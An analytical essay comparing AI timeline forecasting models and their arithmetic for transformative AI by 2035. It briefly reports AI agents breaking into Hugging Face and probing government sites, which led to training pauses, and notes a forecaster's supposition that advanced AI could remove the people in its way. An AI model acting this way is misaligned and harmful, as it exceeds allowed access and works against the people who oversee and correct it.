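Hobbhahn's best guess is 16 years earlier than Cotra's median, although he assumed slower hardware progress. Much of the change comes from model size. He thought brains might be larger than necessary because people have little data to learn from and can't learn in parallel. In Cotra's formula, shrinking the model from ten times the brain's size to a third of it lowers the compute requirement about 500-fold. At 2.5-fold yearly growth in compute, that alone moves the date almost seven years earlier for the hypotheses that depend on model size.

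Hobbhahn's more general complaint was that Bio Anchors was overconfident. Cotra used a wide distribution for the training requirement but fixed values for the rates at which computation gets cheaper and algorithms improve. He thought these rates should have been distributions too, and should have changed over time.

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the elaborate structure of Bio Anchors hid its dependence on one or two guesses. His main example was the price of computation. If prices never fell after 2020, the model would still give a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100. If computation became about 900 times cheaper, the chance would be 52%, and with the full price drop Cotra expected, it would be 78%.

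Those figures show that the price matters, but they don't show a flaw in the model. The first three orders of magnitude add 18 points and the next four add 26. That is about six points per order of magnitude, as it should be for a distribution spread over 20 orders of magnitude. Cotra's price trend contributes less than two orders of magnitude by 2035. The underestimate of algorithmic progress matters much more, since it adds up to about five over the same period.

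Nostalgebraist mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly, as another forecast that readers had little reason to trust. Astral Codex Ten concludes that he was right that the model depends on a few weak guesses, but that he emphasised the wrong one. That seems fair for a forecast of 2035, though for 2100 it is reasonable to worry about the price of computation.

With so much freedom, forecasters may choose a date and then find inputs to match. Kokotajlo replaced each value in Cotra's spreadsheet with one he thought more accurate and got a median of about 2030. He accepts that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, but says working with this one changed his. His preferred values for the requirement, gap and software returns in Davidson's model put the final acceleration in mid-2028. Such exercises show what someone would have to believe to expect AGI by a certain date, but they don't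 provide independent evidence for that date.

### What ranges and correlations would have changed

According to Astral Codex Ten, if the growth rates had been entered as ranges, a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified algorithmic progress as crucial and left more room for early dates. Cotra did discuss which inputs mattered and gave readers tools to change them, but her model assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

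The toy calculation can test this suggestion. Suppose that a forecaster in 2022 expects 3.6-fold yearly growth with a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude, so that one standard deviation either way spans 1.8-fold to 7.2-fold. By 2035 the standard deviation for total growth is 13 × 0.3 = 3.9 orders of magnitude. If this uncertainty is independent of the 4 orders of magnitude already in the calculation, the combined standard deviation is √(4² + 3.9²), or 5.6. The probability by 2035 then rises from 21% to 28%.

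That is a small correction compared with the 76% at the measured rate, because putting a range around a wrong central estimate does not correct it. The range would have been useful for showing which inputs to investigate, since growth contributes almost as much uncertainty in this example as the training requirement. Cotra had named horizon length as the largest source of uncertainty, according to Epoch AI, and had put the least research into algorithms.

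Allowing for correlations would have helped a little more. Suppose the growth rates of spending, prices and algorithms each have a standard deviation of 0.1. The error in the total by 2035 then has a standard deviation of 2.3 orders of magnitude if their errors are independent, and 3.9 if they move together. The errors in the older forecasts were mostly in the same direction. Adding a moderate tendency for low requirements to go with fast growth, as Davidson did, raises the toy model's probability further, to 32%.

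The effect of the ranges also depends on whether they represent yearly variation or error in the long-run trend. If growth varies independently from year to year, good and bad years mostly cancel, and a yearly standard deviation of 0.3 builds up to only 1.1 orders of magnitude by 2035. An error of the same size in the long-run trend builds up to 3.9. A forecaster who models only yearly variation around a fixed trend would therefore miss most of the uncertainty.

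Davidson's simulation already used ranges for its inputs and correlations between them, and its median year was still 2043. The AI Futures Model replaces the biological requirement, but its output is also sensitive to some of its inputs.

Measuring growth corrects errors about it more effectively than widening the ranges does, and fewer years remain for new errors to build up. The toy calculation can be restarted in 2026 from a largest run worth about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, leaving out the requirements that such a run would already have met. The probability by 2035 is then 35% at 3.6-fold growth and 77% at 10.7-fold, a difference of 42 points, down from 56. Disagreement about the requirement still moves the probability almost as much as before. At 3.6-fold growth, a mean of 36 now gives 27% and a mean of 31 gives 66%, a difference of 39 points, down from 43.

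## Models that start from the automation of AI research

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 still measures progress in effective compute, but it bases the amount required on coding tests instead of the brain. It starts with the narrower question of when AI could do all the programming at a company that builds AI.

The AI Futures Project divides the path into three stages. In the first, AI becomes an Automated Coder. In the second, it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) once its research taste matches the best human researcher's. In the third, AI improves AI without human researchers until progress approaches the limits of intelligence.

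### A requirement taken from task lengths

METR times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. The AI Futures Model uses the 80% horizon. The forecaster picks a horizon at which AI could replace the coding staff, counts how many doublings away it is, and converts the doublings into effective compute:

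log E_AC = log E_now + g × (1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹)

Here n is the number of doublings, and g is how far the logarithm of effective compute must rise for the next one. The factor d sets whether later doublings get easier. If d is 1, every doubling takes the same growth in effective compute. If d is 0.9, each takes 10% less than the one before, and horizons grow faster than exponentially.

METR's own extrapolation projects time horizons by calendar date. Linking horizons to effective compute instead lets the trend slow down when companies run short of chips and speed up when AI helps with research.

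The table uses round numbers to show how strongly the wait for an Automated Coder depends on d. It assumes that the present horizon is one hour, the next doubling takes five months, and effective compute grows steadily.

| Horizon required | Doublings | d = 0.9 | d = 1 | d = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 7.4 | 2.3 years | 3.1 years | 4.3 years |
| One working year | 11.0 | 2.9 years | 4.6 years | 7.7 years |
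| 100 working years | 17.6 | 3.5 years | 7.3 years | 18.1 years |

With d at 0.9, the wait cannot exceed 50 months, however long the required horizon is. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, changing d alone can move the arrival of the Automated Coder in the AI Futures Model from 2028 to 2049. The required horizon is just as uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the two forecasters who presented the model, asks whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years.

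The project argues for a d below 1 because it expects AI to eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. The horizon must then become infinite at some date, whereas an exponential trend stays finite at every date. This is a good reason to expect the trend to steepen eventually, but it does not show that this will happen before the Automated Coder arrives.

The data are also inconclusive. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence that METR's trend has sped up since 2023, but the curve that best predicted held-out data was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models apparently behind the change. That is a single change of slope, not a series of doublings that keep getting easier. In December 2025 Kokotajlo also leaned against reading the speed-up as evidence for a low d, because other benchmarks had sped up too and companies had been expanding reinforcement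 learning at a pace they couldn't sustain for long. When he switched to a pure exponential trend, his Automated Coder date moved five years later, to 2034, or to 2030 if the trend used the recent doubling time of about four months.

The horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research estimates that it is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on typical internal tasks at AI companies. A factor of 20 is more than four doublings, or nearly two years at five months per doubling. Redwood Research did not think the gap for internal tasks was growing quickly. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disagrees, citing OpenAI figures for June to October 2026 in which the 80% horizon on the company's real research work grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If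 that continues, the Automated Coder will need a longer horizon on METR's tests than forecasters assumed.

### What automated coding adds

Once the forecaster has set the requirement, the model calculates how quickly the company approaches it. Leaving out constants, the main equations are:

E = training compute × S

coding labour = (average over tasks of (human + AI labour)^−2)^(−1/2)

X = (a × (experiment compute^0.65)^ρ + (1 − a) × (coding labour^0.5)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

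growth of S per unit of time = S^(1−β) × T × X

S is software efficiency, X is the rate at which the company completes experiments, and T is research taste. The company divides its compute in fixed proportions among training models, running experiments and running AI coders.

The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Tasks substitute poorly for one another here. By the earlier formula for the limit on automation, automating half of all tasks could multiply output by up to 8 with Davidson's value for ρ, but only by up to 2.8 with the −2 in the coding equation. The square root reduces the effect further, because 100 times as many coders working in parallel count as only 10 times as much useful labour.

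Experiments also limit the pace of research. The median ρ in the equation for X is about −0.155, so extra coders only partly make up for scarce computing power. The 90% interval for research speed with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times the present speed. At the low end, the Automated Coder would be useful to the company but would not start an explosion.

### Research taste

Better research taste raises the value of each experiment, so it helps even when computing power is fixed. The model sets a median researcher's taste at 1 and that of someone better than 99.9% of researchers at 3.7. The two are 3.1 standard deviations apart, and each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. AI's taste, measured in standard deviations, rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. In the median case, a tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies AI's taste by about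 1.8.

The company replaces only the researchers whose taste is worse than the AI's, so average taste rises slowly at first, and faster once the AI's taste is better than that of most of the staff.

In the third stage, the question is whether taste improves quickly enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Let m be the number of doublings of taste for each doubling of effective compute. If nothing improves except taste, the time research takes to double its speed changes each round by a factor of

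b = 2^(β/m − 1)

This is the formula for returns to software research used earlier, with m/β in place of r. The median values are 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, which makes b about 1.2, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, b is below 1 and progress keeps accelerating through taste alone, which the project calls a taste-only singularity. In the others, progress can still continue with new chips.

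The evidence for m is thin. The AI Futures Project estimated it from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various other measures. By August 2026, a group called P-Zero Research had run a more direct test. In preliminary results reported by the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Partly because of this work, Eli Lifland, the other forecaster, raised the rate at which taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 and the advantage of top researchers from 3.7 to 4. Together these changes raise m by about a sixth. Applied to the December medians, this modest increase cuts the lengthening per doubling from 20% to about 7%, which brings the median case close to the threshold.

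The scale may also be meaningless far above the human range. Before the model's limits on taste take effect, a score nine standard deviations above the median would make an AI's choice of experiments about 45 times as valuable as a median researcher's, but no one has observed a researcher that far above the median.

### The forecasts since December 2025

The project publishes the model's results for each forecaster's inputs alongside that forecaster's own forecast. In December 2025, Lifland's inputs produced a median arrival date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved his own median to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. He gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range in both directions.

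| Forecast | Milestone | Median from the model | Forecaster's own median | Own probability by January 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2030 | mid-2032 | about 58%, interpolated |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Automated Coder | about 2029 | the same | not published |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | | mid-2030 | not published |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | | mid-2028 | not published |
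| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | | January 2030 | about 67%, interpolated |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | December 2027 | November 2027 | above 90% |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | | January 2029 | 80% |
| All authors, November 2026 | SAR | February 2027 | 2027 | not published |

The interpolated figures assume that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal curve beyond the median. The same method gives 76% for Brendan Halstead, a co-author who stated 80%, so it seems accurate to within several points. Halstead's model output was nearly 90%, which he considered too confident.

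The April figures come from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reply about what might change the forecast already named a solid trend in how much AI speeds up programmers as a better guide than time horizons.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two ways to set the requirement for an Automated Coder. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They prefer uplift, and their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which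 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028.

That date does not depend much on the disputed starting point. Using Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound for present uplift, 1.04, moves it to spring 2030, and using the figure of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported moves it to autumn 2027. But the doubling time matters more than this suggests, and most of the evidence for it comes from the same staff surveys.

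Kokotajlo got similar dates from uplift, revenue and time horizons, which made him more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

The August forecasts are also explicitly conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, without governments or companies slowing it down. They are therefore higher than the forecasters' unconditional probabilities would be. Earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but some forecasters had assumed there would be none, so the December percentages are ambiguous on this point.

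#### The November revision

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the model's probability of an effect this large by that month had been below 4%.

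They then kept only the simulated histories that matched the estimate. In these, the median date for a SAR is February 2027. The median is later if the histories must also match a 1.2-fold effect in May 2026, because AI's contribution then grows less steeply. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the authors now expect a SAR in 2027 if no one deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Lifland's previous median for a SAR was about 2030.

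Filtering runs against new evidence is reasonable when the model's equations are right and only its inputs are uncertain. The surviving runs came from a small part of the model's range, and its builders are still trying to find out why it was wrong. If the equations are at fault, the runs that happen to match November may be a poor guide to 2027.

The estimate is also hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. At the low end of METR's range, with the same 80% share, AI's effect would be only about 1.2-fold. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the revision goes in the right direction but puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. His view fits the evidence better than a confident date does, because the case for 2027 depends heavily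 on one estimate.

### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa built METR's model of February 2026 to see whether the AI Futures Model's conclusions survive without most of its parts. He left out time horizons and made no separate allowance for research taste. Two equations remain:

growth of S per unit of time = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E_half))

L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research that AI can do. E_half is the effective compute at which f reaches 50%, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. At 99% automation, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour. But the exponent α is about 0.21 at the middle of METR's ranges, so 100 times the labour raises research output only 2.6-fold.

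| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of AI research automated in January 2026 | 25–50% |
| 1/v, slowness of automation | 1.5–4.2 |
| Labour's share, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12–0.35 |
| Total returns, α + ζ | 0.8–1 |
| β, how fast improvements get harder | 0.3–1 |
| Human labour | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slower |

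A reader can roughly reproduce the result by hand. Suppose AI did 37.5% of the research in January 2026, and 1/v is 2.85. To reach 99%, ln(f / (1 − f)) must rise by 5.1, so the logarithm of effective compute must rise by 2.85 × 5.1, or 14.6. This means effective compute must grow by a factor of about two million. If software grows 5-fold and compute 2.6-fold each year, effective compute grows 13-fold a year and reaches the required level in 5.7 years, in autumn 2031.

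METR gives the full model's median as mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another. This is later than the hand calculation, probably because compute growth slows after 2029 and improvements get harder, and these effects outweigh the help from AI. Most of the 40 simulated histories that METR plots reach 99% automation by the early to middle 2030s. By 2035, most have software 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient as at the start, and research output has risen by a factor of 300 to 3,000. Growth in compute contributes more to that output than growth in labour does.

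METR does not publish a probability for 2035. At a constant pace, the fastest combination of starting share and v in its ranges gives autumn 2028 and the slowest gives spring 2035, so later dates are unlikely under the model. The spread is narrow in large part because the inputs vary independently, unlike Davidson's, and every run uses the same path for compute and human labour.

Kwa's model makes three deliberately conservative assumptions: automation approaches 100% without reaching it, tasks cannot substitute for one another, and capabilities do not grow faster than exponentially unless inputs do. He spent about 15 hours on the work and calls the model's inputs educated guesses. He also sees no good way to test the model on earlier years, because AI did very little research before 2025.

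He concludes from this and other variations that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That claim is too strong, because Lifland's August forecast, which uses a more detailed model and assumes full-speed development, still gives about a one-in-three chance that even the Automated Coder arrives after 2034.

### Does the extra detail help?

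The AI Futures Project models research taste separately, which lets it estimate how long the later stages take. METR's model cannot do this, and Kwa uses it only to estimate when AI automates research. The AI Futures Project can also use its larger model to estimate the effects of a policy that reduces the compute available for AI development.

Each part added to a model can introduce an error. The project's earlier model, built for the AI 2027 scenario, predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted it in December 2031 with Lifland's median inputs. Two of the five years' difference came from lowering the estimate of AI's early effect on research. The old model had left out diminishing returns, and it contained a bug that exaggerated how much the AI of the next few years would help. Slower projected growth in compute and labour added about a year, accounting for the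 compute needed to run experiments added another, and revised inputs added the last. Only a small part of the change came from new observations of AI.

A simpler model tends to contain fewer such mistakes, but it depends on guesses just as much. METR avoids the troublesome factor d by assuming an S-shaped relation between effective compute and automation, but then has to guess how steep the curve is. One colleague preferred a range for 1/v that starts at 2.1 instead of 1.5. At the midpoint, this change moves the hand-calculated date about seven months later.

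METR's November estimate fits the simple model no better than the complex one. For automation alone to speed up software progress 1.7-fold, 1/(1 − f) would have to be about 12 when α is 0.21, so AI would already have to be doing 92% of the research. Even with the highest α in METR's range, the share would be 78%. The hand calculation gives about 56% for November 2026. Either the estimate is too high, or AI's work helps research more than it does in either model.

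Before November, the two models agreed fairly well, which Kwa took as a sign that the conclusions are robust to simplification. But the models are not independent. Kwa based his equations on the AI Futures Model and took some of his inputs from other forecasts, so both models could be wrong in the same direction.

### From automated research to transformative AI

None of these dates is for the arrival of transformative AI, since even a SAR may excel at AI research without being able to run a hospital or a construction firm. Kwa calls the 2035 outcomes in his simulations "clearly transformative AI", but the output he measures is AI research. According to METR (2025), experts disagree about whether automating that research would transform the economy at all.

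A forecast of transformative AI that starts from the automation of AI research must add the time it takes to extend AI's abilities beyond research. The AI Futures Model does this by forecasting Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project describes its translation from research skills to general skills as very rough. In January 2026, Lifland's own median for TED-AI was January 2035, about two and a half years after the median date he had given in December for the Automated Coder.

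TED-AI is also a lower bar than Davidson's full automation. It must be able to automate 95% of American remote jobs, but it only has to automate any tenth of them at once, using half of the country's AI compute. Davidson requires enough copies to do all the work. To get from TED-AI to full automation, a forecaster must allow for the extra chips to run those copies, and then for the time organisations take to adopt the technology.

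Halstead gives a 60% probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, which allows a rough estimate of the probability of transformative AI by 2035. Suppose transformative AI arrives by 2035 in 80% of the cases where the Automated Coder arrives before 2030, and in 30% of the cases where the Automated Coder arrives between 2030 and 2035. The probability of transformative AI is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 54%. If those shares are instead 50% and 10%, the probability is 32%. Both figures assume development at full speed. A 25% chance of a deliberate slowdown that delays transformative AI past 2035 would lower them to about 41% and 24%.

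## From capable AI to a transformed economy

Cotra's milestone is an economic effect of AI, output that doubles every two and a half years. Davidson's probabilities for 2035 are for AI that could readily automate every cognitive task, whether or not anyone uses it. In Davidson's simulation, growth that fast comes before full automation, because AI that can do most tasks is enough to produce it. At the median, the doubling time for output is 8.4 years when full automation is five years away and 2.4 years when it is two years away.

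Taken literally, these figures make the economic milestone, Cotra's growth rate, more likely by the end of 2035 than the technical one, full automation. The chance of reaching that growth rate by the end of 2035 would equal the chance of full automation by the end of 2037. If full automation has not arrived by the end of 2026, the chance of reaching the growth rate by the end of 2035 is 32% with the higher training requirements and 58% with the lower ones, compared with 26% and 52% for full automation by the same date.

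Davidson warns that the simulated growth is probably too fast, because organisations in the model adopt each new AI immediately. With a two-year lag in adoption, the economic transformation would coincide with full automation, and with a longer lag it would come afterwards.

### Investors who choose how much to spend

In Davidson's model, spending grows at rates he picked in advance, with one set of rates before wake-up and another after. Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, described in *GATE* (2025), calculates spending instead. Each year, an imaginary "social planner" divides world output between consumption, ordinary machines and buildings, AI chips, hardware research and software research. The planner tries to maximize an average household's satisfaction from consumption over time, discounting future consumption by 5% a year. A dollar spent on chips is therefore worthwhile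 if the consumption it eventually brings outweighs the consumption given up now.

The first of GATE's three modules turns money into effective compute. Better algorithms improve every chip already installed, but better chip designs help only with new purchases, and 30% of the installed stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Hardware and software efficiency both follow the rule

growth rate of efficiency = θ × efficiency^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

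where θ fits the equation to present growth and φ sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. The default λ is only 0.14, so ten times the research budget makes progress just 38% faster. Growth also slows to zero as efficiency approaches a ceiling. For software the default ceiling is 10,000 times the 2025 level, which algorithms improving three-fold a year would reach in 2033. Epoch AI calls this figure highly speculative and considers anything from 100 to a trillion.

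Expanding the stock of chips quickly costs extra, since factories and specialised equipment take time to build. If x is the year's new chips as a share of the existing stock, the average cost per chip rises by a factor of

((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / 8x

at the default settings. Adding 10% to the stock costs about a third more per chip than it would without this friction. Adding 100% costs ten times as much per chip. If the planner then spent ten times more again, the addition would rise only to about 2.2 times the existing stock. Ordinary capital is much easier to expand, and adding 100% to it in a year costs only half as much again.

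The automation module converts effective compute into a share of tasks. About 10% of tasks count as automated at the start, and that share stays flat until training compute, including an allowance for longer thinking, reaches about 10^30.6 FLOP. It then rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

share automated = 10% + 90% × (log₁₀ C − 30.6) / 5.9

Each order of magnitude of compute adds about 15 percentage points to automation, which is complete at 10^36.5 FLOP. Epoch AI takes that requirement from Cotra, whose figure assumes 2020 algorithms, but measures software efficiency from 2025. GATE's default therefore omits five years of algorithmic progress, which at a threefold gain per year amounts to more than two orders of magnitude. By itself, this omission makes GATE's predicted dates too late.

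Even when AI can automate a task, the available compute limits how many digital workers can do it. GATE calculates that number by dividing the compute available for running AI by the amount each worker needs for the task, which ranges from 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest work to 10²⁴ for the hardest. The 10²⁸ FLOP a year available at the start could run ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task, but only 10,000 on the hardest.

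The economic module combines human and digital work with the same kind of task formula as Davidson's, using a slightly lower ρ of −0.65. With N for the combined work and K for machines and buildings, output is proportional to

N^0.65 × K^0.35

Part of that output pays for the next round of investment. The GATE model includes no technological progress outside AI, so it leaves out any boost that AI gives to medicine or materials science. *GATE* acknowledges that this may make its growth estimates too low.

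### An implausible default

With the model's default settings, the planner immediately invests about a quarter of world output in AI. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, give the optimal investment for 2025 as $25 trillion. The model's estimate of what companies spent on AI computing in 2024 is about $200 billion, less than a hundredth as much. In the simulation, world output then grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

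GATE's planner spends so much because it knows that full automation is coming. People earn about $50 trillion a year from work, so getting AI to do that work sooner is worth enormous sums, even if the chips earn little at first. Davidson's investors don't base their budgets on an expected return, so their spending would keep growing on schedule even if AI products disappointed, whereas GATE's planner would cut back.

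GATE has the better theory of investment, but Davidson's crude rule is more useful for a forecast of 2035 because it roughly matches the data. In Davidson's model, spending on the largest training run grows after wake-up about as fast as it has in reality, while the starting point of GATE's optimal plan is off by a factor of a hundred.

Epoch AI added three optional frictions to make the results more realistic. The first makes research spending less effective, to represent companies that can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries, but it hardly changes the initial investment. The second makes investors doubt that full automation is possible. If they give a 50% chance that AI will never get past 30% of tasks, the first two frictions together lower AI's share of world output from 24% to about 15%, which is still far above anything observed. The third stops workers from changing tasks.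 With all three switched on, output grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and by more than 30% a year around full automation.

Potlogea and Ho conclude that rapid growth arises more easily than they had expected, and that the world may be investing too little in AI. In the default run, growth can exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. That result depends on how quickly AI takes over those tasks. With today's machines and buildings, even unlimited digital workers on 30% of tasks would raise output only about 1.8-fold. That is growth of more than 20% a year if it happens over three years, but it adds only 3% a year over twenty. The planner's huge investments compress the change into a few years, so the growth rates are credible only if those investments are.

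Unrealistic spending in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) distorts the model's dates less than its growth projections, because steep chip costs and the low λ mean that spending a hundred times too much produces far less than a hundred times too much progress. According to the model's announcement, even conservative assumptions about research lead to enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. 2035 falls in the middle of that period, and GATE assigns no probability to it.

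GATE's outputs show what would follow if its assumptions held, and Epoch AI states in the documentation that they aren't its forecasts. The qualitative patterns are more reliable than the numbers. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* (2025) lists fitting the model to real-world data as work still to do. In a review of GATE, the economist Ben Golub pointed out that its planner doesn't stand in for a market, which limits what the model can show about policy. For instance, a company with market power might hold back a capable system or rush it out, whereas a planner has no competitors. Golub also expected the way people work with AI to change a great deal over the period, although GATE keeps it fixed.

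### What slows the effects down

In Davidson's milestone, "readily" means that organisations could adjust within a year if they made it a priority, but most won't. Regulations may reserve some work for people, such as that of judges and lawyers, and customers may not trust a machine. Davidson therefore expects AI's effect on the world to build up more slowly than its capabilities.

He makes an exception for very advanced AI, which could speed up its own deployment or remove the people who stand in its way. Suppose AI that can do 20% of tasks exists in 2030 and takes six years to spread, while AI that can do all of them exists in 2035 and takes one. Although the two systems arrive five years apart, both would reach their full economic effect in 2036. Slow adoption of earlier systems can thus make the transformation more sudden, and people who judge AI by its effect on output would get very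 little warning.

Workers who lose their tasks to AI also need time to find others. Davidson's simulation assumes they move instantly, and GATE can model only instant movement or none. Under the task formula, if AI takes over half of all tasks and the displaced workers move to the other half, output rises two- to eight-fold. If they stay idle, output doesn't grow when AI only matches what they produced, and rises at most four-fold with unlimited AI. Idleness therefore halves the upper limit, but four-fold growth within a decade would still be extraordinary.

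Physical work could hold back the economy for longer. GATE treats all tasks alike and lets software do even the jobs that would need robots. *GATE* explains that nobody has good measurements of what physical tasks are worth or how productive robots would be at them. Davidson leaves physical tasks to machines and equipment, and guesses that unlimited AGIs with today's equipment would raise output about six-fold. At Cotra's growth rate, a rise of that size takes about six and a half years. Transformative growth could therefore start despite a shortage of machines, but it would end unless AI also helped to build more of them.

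Construction times matter more for a deadline as close as 2035. Chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, according to figures Epoch AI uses to set GATE's costs. A factory meant to supply chips for 2035 has to start construction by about 2033, before anyone can be sure it will be needed.

Both models also leave out data and the simulated workplaces in which AI practises a job, known as training environments, so their forecasts could be too early, especially for skills that AI can learn only through physical experiments. Davidson suggests that a fuller model might have a single gap, which developers could cross with either more compute or more and better data. Rising investment and help from AI would increase the supply of data too, but he notes that, unlike compute and algorithmic efficiency, the amount of high-quality data wasn't already doubling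 every one to three years.

Davidson allows about 30% for such frictions, which lengthens a three-year takeoff by about eleven months. If takeoff still begins at the same time, the probability of full automation by the end of 2035 falls by two or three percentage points. His other adjustment adds ten percentage points to the probability that takeoff lasts less than a year. This raises the probability of full automation by 2035, because a sudden jump in ability could bring it forward. Neither adjustment includes the extra time the whole economy needs to adopt the technology.

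The 30% is modest because his dates depend most on delays within AI research, where there are few regulations and no distrustful customers, and where competition gives companies another reason to hurry.

### Adoption in 2026

The evidence so far supports Davidson's distinction between AI companies and everyone else. The share of businesses telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, it would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms. By contrast, OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute running AI coders grew 100-fold in six months.

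The two figures measure different things, so the contrast is only rough. The Census figure counts firms that use AI, not how much work AI does for them. A firm that uses a chatbot for its letters counts as much as one that has automated its accounts, and the figure wouldn't rise if firms that already use AI used it more. Adoption can also speed up when the product improves. Still, for the economy to double every two and a half years by 2035, AI has to spread through ordinary firms much faster than it has so far, or a few firms that use it heavily have to grow very large.

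Greater use of AI doesn't guarantee greater output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). A programmer who writes code faster still has to decide what to build, test the code and get it approved.

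The task formula gives a rough idea of how large those other steps would have to be. Suppose coding output rises 2.8-fold, everything else stays the same, and ρ is −0.5. If coding makes up about 30% of the work, finished products then rise by 30%. That share is plausible, so the finding is consistent with an ordinary bottleneck, which should loosen as AI learns the other steps. But the flat downloads suggest that people also have only so much use for more software, a limit the formula doesn't include. Neither Davidson's model nor GATE allows for the possibility that AI's first products are things the world already has plenty of.

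### Delay on purpose

Davidson's adjustment covers ordinary testing and gradual release. It explicitly excludes an unusually large effort to slow down, such as delaying deployment for more than six months because of catastrophic risks. The AI Futures Project likewise assumes in its August 2026 forecasts that nobody deliberately slows development.

By then that assumption was no longer safe. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training of its latest models again and said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*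 (2026) called for companies and governments to coordinate on the speed of development. President Trump, by contrast, promised not to hold the technology back, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

A two-week pause hardly affects a forecast. Davidson's probability of full automation rises by about three percentage points a year around 2035, so a two-week delay lowers it by about a tenth of a point. The pauses matter mainly as evidence that companies will stop when something goes wrong, which makes a longer delay easier to imagine.

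To include a longer delay, a forecaster can read the undelayed curve at an earlier date. If q is the chance of a slowdown that postpones arrival by d years, then

P(by 2035) = (1 − q) × P₀(by 2035) + q × P₀(by 2035 − d)

where P₀ is the probability assuming no slowdown. Take a delay of two years, with Davidson's higher requirements. About 24% of his simulated histories reach full automation by the end of 2033. Removing the 4% that arrive by the end of 2026 leaves 20 out of 96, or roughly 20%. A certain delay of two years therefore lowers the probability by the end of 2035 from 26% to 20%. If the delay has a 40% chance of happening, the probability is 24%. With the lower requirements, a certain delay lowers it from 52% to 45%, and a 40% chance of one gives 49%.

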